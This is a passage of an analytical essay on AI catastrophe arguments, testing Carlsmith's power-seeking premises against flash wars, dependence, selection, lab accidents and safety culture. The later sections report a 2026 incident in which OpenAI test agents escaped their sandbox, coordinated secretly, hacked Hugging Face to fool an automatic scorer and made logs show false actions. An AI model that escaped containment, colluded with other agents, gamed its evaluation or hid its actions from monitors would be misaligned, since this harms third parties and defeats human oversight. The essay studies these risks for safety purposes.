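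Governments might allow a loss of control even if they understood the danger. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automated less. They automate anyway because they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One system then mistakenly detects an attack, which starts a war that ends before anyone works out how it began.

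Like Carlsmith's share-trading program, the system that starts this war has the objective its designers gave it and acts on a false belief. It doesn't try to gain power or resist being switched off, so premise 4 could be false throughout. The outcome in premise 5 probably wouldn't occur either, since the survivors would still control whatever was left. A flash war would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a terrible war that humanity survives seems more likely.

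Automated warfare is still a split hazard because it also affects the premises. A power-seeking system that controlled weapons could more easily do a trillion dollars of damage, and people would find it harder to regain control afterwards.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could influence a military crisis without being allowed to fire weapons, by advising the people who decide. To see how such models reason under pressure, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender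 to all-out nuclear war.

The simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. Only the affected model was informed, so the escalation looked deliberate to its opponent. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
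|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, when it chose a lesser but already extreme nuclear action and the simulation raised it to the maximum. (Some footnotes in the paper describe these strikes as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text attributes them to accidents.) These two games come closest to the feared case of a malfunction turning a severe crisis into total war. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

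GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A deadline in these games meant that a losing position would become final after a certain turn. The models did not have less time to think, so the result does not confirm that faster combat is more dangerous. Payne also notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

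Each percentage in the table comes from only a few games, and Gemini's 7 percent represents a single game. The games also had winners and losers, and the instructions made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks. A model might use a nuclear weapon in such a game and still be unlikely to advise a real government to use one.

A much larger study found more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country was making the decision, sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, and asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each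 model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten it in 8 to 22 percent.

The different formats may explain much of the difference in results. A single multiple-choice question has no opponent who lies, escalates and refuses to back down. Jensen and colleagues say that their format does not approximate real use, and they have no human expert answers for comparison. Their low rate of nuclear use therefore doesn't refute Payne's finding about long crises, though it does suggest that a conflict alone isn't enough to make models choose nuclear weapons.

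For automated retaliation, inconsistent answers may matter more than the averages. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A military could therefore get a restrained answer when testing such a system and a different answer to the same question during a real alarm.

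Neither study is evidence for premise 4. The models in Payne's games lied and fought for territory, but he had cast them as national leaders in a conflict and given them the option of lying. If AI systems like these helped start a war, the cause could be bad judgement in a task people had set them.

### From convenience to dependence

People could also lose control in peacetime, through a long series of sensible decisions. AI agents that could do a person's job could also work day and night, and a company could run many copies at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refused to use them to a clothing manufacturer that kept its manual looms. In their story, people first let AI systems draft emails and later let them run whole departments. As the systems deal more with one another, business moves too fast for people to follow, so it makes sense to hand over even more. Few people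 learn skills that are no longer needed, and eventually hardly anyone understands how civilisation works.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that humanity would then have lost effective control, even though no AI system had staged a coup. It compares this future to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people who have forgotten how to look after themselves.

Suppose a city lets an AI system run its power grid. In the first year, engineers can take over within an hour if something goes wrong. Twenty years later, the engineers have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the system has extended the grid in ways that only another AI system could manage. The off switch still works, but nobody uses it because that would cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

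In other cases, people might not want to turn an AI system off. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that some people will grow attached to AI companions, or believe that certain systems deserve rights, and will object to shutting them down.

The same dependence would count towards premise 4 if the AI system had caused it on purpose. Carlsmith lists attempts to "increase human reliance on them" among the ways AI systems might seek power. The grid system was seeking power if it chose its complicated design to make itself indispensable and its designers did not intend that, but not if it chose the design because it was the cheapest. Engineers might be unable to tell which had happened from the finished grid alone.

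Dependence would also make premise 5 more likely. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that power-seeking systems could make better use of an automated economy than of one that needs people to run it. A system that seized an automated factory might need only the passwords to run it, without having to persuade or threaten human workers.

It is harder to say whether dependence could permanently disempower humanity without any power-seeking. An AI system that doesn't seek power should help people relearn what they have forgotten, so lost skills alone would be a temporary problem. For example, a city that wanted human engineers to run its grid again could ask the grid's AI system to train them and to simplify the grid over several years.

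Competition would probably be the strongest obstacle to recovery. A country that moved work back from AI systems to people would become poorer and slower than its rivals, and perhaps weaker in war. Every country might prefer to regain control but be afraid to go first. This could last a very long time, but it may not be permanent, because an international agreement could end it.

Even permanent dependence might not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's 95 percent for premise 6 applies to a world where systems with faulty objectives have taken power. Systems that do what their users ask might leave people rich, safe and idle, and some would call that a good future. In gradual dependence, people would choose every step but never the result, so it differs from both the willing sharing of power that he accepts and the imposed disempowerment that he fears. Anyone who accepts this path to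 disempowerment therefore needs a separate estimate of how bad the outcome would be.

### Gradual takeover and accumulating damage

Two papers from 2025 develop related arguments that do not rely on people losing their skills. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list both among the catastrophic risks from a race to artificial general intelligence, separately from takeover by misaligned systems.

The first, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and others, describes a world where each AI system may do what its user intends. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, competition and failures of coordination lead people to rely more and more on AI, and so to transfer power to it. Eventually human feedback no longer steers the systems that society depends on. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt, however skilled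 its citizens are.

People may not control the combined result of many AI systems even if each system does what some person intends, just as drivers in a traffic jam control their own cars but not the jam. A business owner whose AI systems obey every instruction could tell them to slow down, but would then lose customers to an owner who didn't. Someone might object that people still hold the power if every system does what some person intends. That objection is stronger if a few owners become powerful enough to set the terms for everyone else, but then most people would have lost power to other people, which is a different danger.

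Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulative risk ends in social collapse instead. Rapid advances in AI disrupt one part of society after another, and each disruption leaves institutions less stable and less able to respond to the next. The failures then spread from one system to another until society can't recover. For example, a wave of unemployment, a series of cyberattacks on banks and a flood of convincing fake news might each be survivable, but a government still dealing with the first two would struggle to handle the third.

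Gradual takeover could lead to the disempowerment described in premise 5 while the economy continues to run smoothly. Accumulating damage could cause an existential catastrophe without giving AI systems lasting power. Neither argument depends on premise 4, even if the disruption costs far more than a trillion dollars, because that premise covers only damage from power-seeking.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks on their list rest on substantively different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. This seems right when these two risks are compared with a misaligned takeover, which depends on the objectives of particular systems. It is less convincing when they are compared with each other, because both depend on institutions failing to adapt to rapid change. Someone who expects governments to adapt reasonably well should doubt both.

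In the 2023 paper, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. A gradual takeover might not kill anyone, in which case it counts only if losing control of society is itself that bad. People who disagree about how bad that loss would be may also disagree about how serious the risk is, even if they expect the same future.

### Selection among AI systems

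Competition can change which AI systems exist as well as how many jobs they do. Hendrycks and colleagues use an account of natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that it occurs wherever three conditions hold:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. They pass their characteristics on to later generations.
3. Different variants spread at different rates.

These conditions can apply to AI systems as well as living things. Companies build many different AI systems, use the most successful ones as the basis for the next generation, and imitate their rivals' successes. Systems that can work without supervision or replace labour are likely to spread faster. The algorithms that recommend videos and posts have developed in a similar way. Platforms kept and refined the versions that held people's attention longest, and platforms that refused to use them lost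 influence.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also argues that competition will favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. An AI system can be selfish in this sense without having any motive or even knowing what a human is. It behaves selfishly if it does a job so well that many people become unemployed, is so charming that users can't bear to delete it, or helps to build a more intelligent system that people find harder to understand.

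Many of these traits would fall outside premise 4, because a system can have them without trying to gain or keep power.

| Selfish trait | Why it might spread | Could it count towards premise 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces many workers | Companies save money | No, if replacing them is all it does |
| Charms its users | They keep it and object to its removal | Only if it charms them to gain influence |
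| Becomes part of vital infrastructure | Removing it is expensive | Only if it does so to protect itself |
| Breaks rules when it won't be caught | It has more options than systems that obey | Yes, if it deceives people to gain or keep power |
| Prevents people from switching it off | It stays in use longer | Yes, if this is part of its plans |

The last two traits belong under premise 4 only if the designers did not intend them and the system plans to act on them. Selection can produce deceptive behaviour without planning, as it did in Charles Ofria's simulated organisms, which stopped reproducing when he tested them. But a strategically aware agent following the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" would have good reason to hide things from its supervisors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such an agent to outcompete one that never breaks the law, especially where fines are low or cheating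 is hard to detect. Competition would then make premise 4 more probable even if nobody chose a system because it was deceptive.

The broad definition of selfishness makes the general claim easier to defend but less alarming. A power loom that put weavers out of work expanded the influence of looms at the expense of humans, so it was selfish by this definition, as almost any successful machine would be. The claim that AI systems will lie and resist shutdown needs a separate reason to think those traits will help them succeed.

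Buyers may prevent traits such as deception from helping AI systems spread. Dog breeders have shown that people can produce gentle animals by choosing which ones reproduce. Similarly, if customers avoid AI systems that lie to them, honesty will spread. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that people would at first select cooperative systems. They expect this to change when AI systems deal mainly with one another and some are in charge of developing others, because cooperating with humans would then only slow them down. Their answer works only if people have already handed over most of the economy to AI systems. The worst effects of selection would therefore come after people depended heavily on AI, and couldn't explain how that dependence began.

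Selection could in principle disempower humanity even if premise 4 were false. Systems that were merely cheap, likeable and hard to replace might push people out of one activity after another, in which case selection would disempower people by making them dependent on AI. In the 2023 paper's more frightening version, self-preserving systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing, and people can't deactivate them. If those goals are unintended, most of that danger falls under premise 4. An estimate based on the six premises therefore already includes part of the risk from selection, and it includes more of that risk the more actively the selected systems resist control.

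### The power they already have

Carlsmith set aside failures without power-seeking because the harm from such systems is "more easily limited by the power they already have" and people could step in to stop it. This argument works well for a system with a narrow job. A faulty program that selects patients for extra care can do serious harm, but it can't extend its influence beyond the hospital. The argument is much weaker once people have given AI systems control of weapons or the economy, because the power those systems already have is then enough to do enormous harm.

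In a flash war, a retaliation system might shut down at the first command, but the command would come too late. With dependence, people could have decades to notice the problem and discuss it constantly, yet still find that every correction requires giving up more than they are willing to. With selection, switching off one harmful system doesn't help much if competitors with the same traits take over its customers. People would have to change what makes those traits profitable.

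Carlsmith could fairly answer that people decide how much power to hand over and can see the danger in advance. There is some evidence for this. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about using nuclear weapons to people. But even if a person makes the final decision, language models may still shape the assessments and options that person sees, and a president who has a few minutes and a machine's recommendation may not exercise much control in practice.

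Carlsmith also meant his reply to cover only *unintended* AI behaviour. In a gradual takeover, every system might behave as intended, so the reply would not apply.

Carlsmith's disagreement with the AI researcher Andrew Critch is more relevant. A framework by Critch and David Krueger classifies delegation to AI by the number of people and AI systems involved, including "single-single" (one person and one system) and "multi-multi" (many people and many systems). Critch argues that researchers should focus on multi-multi delegation. Carlsmith disagrees in footnote 52, writing that he would feel substantially better about the situation if people solved single-single alignment. He gives no argument for this, and he limits his report to whether AI systems do what a designer or group of designers intends.

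Automated war, dependence and selection come from many people using many systems, so they could remain even if every designer could build an obedient system. Carlsmith could still be right to feel better if single-single alignment were solved, because that would remove much of the danger in premise 4 and give people trustworthy AI systems to help with the rest. One can consistently think that solving it would greatly reduce the total risk and that a serious risk would remain.

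How much trustworthy AI systems could help depends on why people fail to coordinate. If governments automate their weapons because they underestimate the danger, an honest AI adviser could correct them. But the military leaders in the flash war story already know the danger and automate because they don't trust the other side. They would need help checking what their adversaries are doing and reaching an agreement, and an adviser loyal only to them might recommend automating faster.

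## Laboratory accidents and weak safety culture

Organizational risks are the third of the four sources. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer with no rivals and no bad intentions could still cause a catastrophe, because people make mistakes and complex technology fails in unexpected ways. By contrast, generals who automate their weapons and companies that hand whole departments to AI systems are mostly responding to rivals. None of the six premises mentions accidents or laboratories, but accidents can make several of the premises more probable.

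### Disasters without a rival

The precedents come from space flight, nuclear power and weapons research. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board, even though the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down. Three months later, a badly prepared night shift at Chernobyl mishandled a safety test of the reactor's cooling system, causing explosions that contaminated large parts of Europe. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Investigators blamed the leak on a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

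These cases show that a disaster can happen without a competitor, but not that it can happen without pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues partly blame the Challenger disaster on a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety, so the flight went ahead despite evidence of possibly fatal flaws. The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to the military, which presumably kept anthrax because it had enemies. Ending the AI race would remove one reason for haste, but an organisation's own deadlines can still make it rush.

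AI developers also understand their systems less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors. Engineers design reactors from established theory and test the components to extremes, and accidents still happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goes on inside a large AI model. Experts can be badly wrong about what a new technology will do. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and within a few years he supervised the first reactor. A system that performs very well can also have serious undiscovered flaws. KataGo, a program, plays Go far better than people, but researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

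### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents in complex systems are inevitable and, in that sense, normal. Human error is only part of the cause, because the parts of such a system can interact in ways that nobody planned. At Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, a maintenance tag, harmless in itself, covered the lights that showed the position of some valves, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed.

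Designers can't check every combination of parts because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, while a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, but nobody knows all the ones that do.

If Perrow is right, even a very careful developer will have accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes. One way is loose coupling, or separating the parts of a system so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. A laboratory might run its riskiest tests on computers with no connection to the rest of the company.

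Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. These organisations run hazardous and complex operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and still avoid catastrophe. The organisations are preoccupied with failure, and their staff report their own mistakes, study near misses as carefully as real accidents, and practise responding to surprises. On this view, safety depends on the organisation running a technology as well as on the technology's complexity.

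It is unclear how much of this an AI developer could copy. Air traffic controllers do similar work thousands of times, so their past near misses are a good guide to future dangers. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the old one could not. A good record can also be partly luck. The space shuttle programme had never lost a crew before the Challenger disaster in January 1986. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the practices of high-reliability organizations are "not a panacea" and say that AI developers will have to go beyond them.

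The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because Perrow's theory is about whether accidents happen, while the best evidence for high reliability is about how far they spread. An AI model might eventually escape from even the best-run laboratory, and how well the laboratory is run might determine whether it takes an hour or a month for anyone to notice.

### Safety culture and layers of defence

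An organisation has a strong safety culture when its members treat safety as one of their main goals instead of a limit on their work. Written rules aren't enough. Leaders have to take safety seriously, individuals have to feel responsible for it, and people have to be able to raise concerns without fear of punishment. (The overruled risk officer worked at a company where raising concerns achieved nothing.) Staff also have to keep responding to alarms, even when most are false.

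A weak safety culture can make a working safeguard useless. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, before 1977 the US Air Force set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to "00000000", so the locks gave no protection even though they worked as designed.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety or presents ordinary improvements as safety work. Even an honest company would find it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart. Training a model on users' preferences makes it less likely to produce abusive text, but users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training makes the model more capable. A company could believe it was investing in safety while mostly hastening the advanced capabilities described in premise 1.

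No safeguard is perfect, so the usual advice is to use several, which engineers call defence in depth. People often picture this as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a danger gets through only if it meets a hole in every slice. For an AI developer, the slices might be outside testers who try to make the model misbehave, software that monitors for unusual activity, strong information security, and a safety culture.

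If three layers of defence fail independently and each misses one danger in ten, only one danger in a thousand gets past all three. But a weak safety culture can damage every layer at once, because the same tired or complacent staff run all of them. If each layer then misses half of the dangers, one in eight gets through. A fivefold increase in each layer's miss rate makes the combined miss rate 125 times higher. This is a good reason not to treat safety culture as just another layer.

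### Four kinds of accident

Only some laboratory accidents depend on unintended power-seeking. The table applies the two questions to four kinds of accident, and all four are split hazards.

| Accident | How it could make a premise more probable | How it could cause a catastrophe without unintended power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaks, or thieves take it | Careless people can run it, and nobody can recall every copy | Someone uses an obedient copy to do harm |
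| Researchers build a dangerous model in order to study it | The model gets out and seeks power | Someone misuses the model or its designs |
| A coding error reverses part of the training reward | An agent learns an objective that leads it to seek power | A trusted system gives harmful results |
| A test is not contained | An agent gains influence outside the laboratory | An agent damages real systems that it takes for part of the test |

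A leak is hard to reverse because anyone with a copy of a model can make more. It also increases the number of people who can deploy the model, including some who could never have trained it. Carlsmith expects the risk of a bad deployment to grow with that number, so leaks support premise 4. They also support premise 5, because a government that wants to withdraw a dangerous model would have to find every copy.

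A model that is safe enough with its developer could also be unsafe with a thief, because developers rely partly on safeguards outside the model, such as software that monitors what it does, and these don't come with the stolen file. The six premises don't apply to attacks in which a stolen model simply obeys the attacker.

Research that deliberately builds dangerous AI capabilities resembles gain-of-function research in biology, where scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn what it could become. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that such work on advanced AI might uncover abilities much worse than expected. If a team trains a model to seek power inside a sealed test, the behaviour is intended, but it becomes unintended once the model gets out and seeks power over people who had no part in the experiment.

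Banning this research could be a mistake, because it also produces warnings. Carlsmith expects developers to put a lot of effort into provoking power-seeking in contained settings to study it. Suppose an experiment has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but reduces the chance of a later one from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. It is worth doing because it removes twice as much risk as it adds. With a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would add more risk than it removes. The case for such research therefore depends heavily on how good the containment is, and a weak safety culture makes containment worse.

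### A reward with the wrong sign

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a coding error that Daniel Ziegler and others at OpenAI reported in 2019. The OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text. While cleaning up the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Overnight, without anyone stopping it, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

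The error had this effect because this kind of training makes highly rewarded text more likely. Suppose a kind reply earns 2 points, a dull one 0 and a hateful one −2. With the sign reversed, the kind reply earns −2 and the hateful one 2, so training promotes hateful replies as effectively as it would have promoted kind ones.

In Carlsmith's terms, this looks more like misalignment than a breakdown, because the model competently did what its training rewarded. It is debatable whether a text generator of that period had an objective. But even if it had a very bad one, nothing in the story suggests that it sought power. It did not try to reach other computers, hide its output, or resist correction.

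A complete reversal is also unlikely to make premise 3 more probable, since nobody would want to deploy a system that insults every customer. An error in one part of a more complicated reward could be worse. Imagine that an agent's score is its usefulness minus 2 points for each computer it enters without permission:

score = *u* − 2*a*

An agent that stays within its permissions might have a usefulness of 5 and score 5. Another that enters three computers without permission might have a usefulness of 6, but a penalty of 6 reduces its score to 0. A single wrong character in the code could reverse the sign of the penalty. The first agent would still score 5, but the second would score 12. Training would then favour an agent that looks better to customers and has learned to gain access it shouldn't have, which is the kind of system premise 3 is about.

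Careless coding can therefore lead to power-seeking, though it did not in the actual case. Better testing would catch many such errors, but an agent that broke in only when nobody was watching would be hard to tell from one that had simply become better at its job.

### What "deployed" means

Premise 4 is about "deployed" systems, which seems to exclude anything that goes wrong in training or testing. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the development, laboratory or testing environment and gains real-world influence. He admits that this is often gradual, but for simplicity he treats it as a single moment, like a product launch.

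Carlsmith would rather see failures before deployment than after it, because developers have more control over a system they are still testing. If testers catch an agent lying to them, nobody outside the laboratory need be harmed. But an agent might also break out during a test and gain influence that nobody meant to give it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Harm by an agent that has broken out can therefore count towards premise 4 even if the company never released it, while harm that stays inside the laboratory doesn't.

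This reading creates a difficulty with premise 3, because a system can escape even if no one is tempted to deploy it. If premise 3 is false, Carlsmith's calculation leaves out any catastrophe that results from an escape, though he would add a little to his estimate for cases that his premises miss. On his 2021 figures, the chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 31 percent.

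Use inside a company is another borderline case. A developer might never sell its best model but let it write the company's software, including the code that trains the next model. This use seems to meet the definition of deployment because it gives the model plenty of influence over the real world, but a reader who equates deployment with release would overlook it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

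Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was internally evaluating how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but some got out of the test environment. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of software.

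Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes what the agents did and why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Because of a flaw in the test, many had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they had been looking for ways to cheat.

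Early accounts of the motive differed slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers to pass the test, while METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's explanation makes sense if an agent already believed that its task had no solution, because then there was no answer to steal. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected the information to be useful to the whole group and were generally inclined to help one another.

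Much of this fits Carlsmith's description of unintended power-seeking. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, but only the targets in the test. The agents' objectives also seem to have been at fault, because the agents pursued a passing score by means their developers would have forbidden.

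The agents also made a factual mistake. They thought the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but METR says OpenAI had not set up such a check. Unlike the false belief in the share-trading example, this mistake explains only why the agents went to so much trouble. If they had known there was no check, they would probably still have cheated, but with less effort.

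The incident also closely fits unintentional deployment, since a model that nobody planned to release gained influence over another company's systems. It doesn't make premise 4 true, because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The agents were skilled hackers, but it is unclear whether they outperformed the best humans, as Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires.

According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If a model attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of the exercise, the case resembles that of the share-trading system, and premise 4 doesn't cover the harm. If the model recognises that the target is real and carries on, the case is closer to OpenAI's. Either way, the victim would suffer the same damage, and better containment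 would help.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its technical report of August 2026 makes it possible to follow them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | An internal team observes some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity from a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
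| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | They shut the service down and repair the weaknesses they know about |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI has not yet detected the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
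| 19–20 July | New alerts lead investigators to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. Responders repaired weaknesses in early July but treated the events largely as a series of technical faults. The leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen signs of it in May. Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. A high-reliability organization tries to prevent this kind of failure by treating each near miss as evidence of how a future accident could happen.

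OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This resembles Perrow's idea of a normal accident, in which several conditions interact in a way nobody foresaw. The description is less convincing for July than it would have been for May, because by July agents had already communicated, reached the internet and taken control of a service. Most of the conditions were therefore familiar, even though the combination may have been rare.

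The delay may also have affected the models. The research agents that set up the new message channel in July were trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. They may have learned that such behaviour is rewarded. If so, the company's slow response to a security problem helped produce a model with worse objectives, and so contributed to the difficulty described in premise 3. This is a guess, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

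METR's work is the best outside check on the events, but METR assessed the agents, not OpenAI's safety practices. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

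The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for improvement. Public information about the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The admissions are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent such failures, but OpenAI might have left others out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

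### Does weak safety culture belong to a premise?

None of the six premises mentions safety culture, but weak safety culture makes at least three of them more probable.

Weak safety culture affects premise 3 in much the same way as competition does. A company that tests carelessly, or that believes its own safetywashing, will accept a larger number of unsafe systems. It may also cut research that would have made safe systems easier to build. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2023 that there were fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every paper on AI safety, and proposed that at least 30 percent of a laboratory's research scientists should work on safety.

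Premise 4 depends on culture more directly. Carlsmith thinks a developer's beliefs about a system depend on testing, earlier experience with similar problems, and how well the decision-makers reason in general. An organisation that punishes bad news will do worse on all three. It is also more likely to let a system escape, which can make premise 4 true without anyone deciding to deploy the system.

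The speed of response matters for premise 5. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, and OpenAI took about another week to connect the attack with its own tests. That delay was survivable. Carlsmith points out that a system that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers may be very hard to remove, so a similar delay with a more capable system could determine whether people regain control.

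In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one. There is some support for that fear, because some agents developed ways to make the record show one action while they took another. METR found small-scale examples of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents were always trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, though the same ability could hide a later incident from people. But companies and governments have now seen a striking example of what to look for, so the next warning could be easier to recognise.

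Carlsmith presumably allowed for some carelessness in his estimates for premises 3 to 5. When he explains why power-seeking systems would be hard to make safe, he refers to the safety record of high-security biology laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons facilities, which he finds "very far from comforting". A reader who thinks AI companies are more careless than he assumed should raise those estimates rather than add the whole of organizational risk to them.

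Harm that doesn't involve power-seeking should be counted separately from harm that does. For example, a careless laboratory could leak a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or sell a medical system with a coding error. The same remedies may reduce both kinds of harm, since a company that investigates near misses properly will catch some power-seeking agents and some ordinary bugs.

### Passive damage and active resistance

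Carlsmith sharply distinguishes most accidents from the one he fears, in which an AI system seeks power. Such a system would try to spread and to stop people from removing it, and it might be more intelligent than the people working against it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

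An ordinary accident gets through several layers of defence only when their holes happen to line up, but an intelligent opponent can look for the holes and try again after each failure. The calculation that gave one chance in a thousand assumed that the three safeguards fail independently, which no longer holds if one agent can learn from the first safeguard how to defeat the second. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July and now recommends overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that any single one may fail.

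The contrast explains why power-seeking is especially dangerous, but it doesn't show that passive accidents stay small. Carlsmith himself compares escaped power-seeking systems to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, though a virus has no plans and doesn't know that anyone is fighting it. He says that a facility storing such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. In a footnote, he concedes that self-replicating things, such as pathogens and computer viruses, are closer to his concern than nuclear waste is, though they lack intelligence.

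A virus can spread widely without any intelligence, as Covid-19 did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. A much deadlier organism, such as one the research agent with the shortened test designed by mistake, might be just as hard to contain. Carlsmith's argument that people would correct a passive failure applies to the agent, but not to an organism that has already escaped.

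A single incident can also involve both passive and active dangers. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service. The material was as passive as radioactive dust, but it became dangerous again because OpenAI hadn't found and removed it before another agent came across it.

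## Malicious use and the requirement that power-seeking be unintended

In malicious use, someone uses AI to cause harm deliberately. This is hard to fit into the power-seeking argument, because premises 3 and 4 are about power-seeking that designers did not intend. Hendrycks and colleagues list four hazards under malicious use: bioterrorism, the release of uncontrolled agents, persuasion, and concentration of power. Individuals and small groups are the main worry in the first two, and governments and large companies in the last. Either group could use persuasion.

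### Bioterrorism

A plague can be catastrophic without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues put the death toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they compare to four billion deaths today. AI could change who can start one. In their hypothetical story, a biotechnology company shares a model for designing cures with approved researchers, and within weeks the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has been trying for years to make a deadly virus but lacks the expertise. With the model's help it succeeds, and the virus kills millions.

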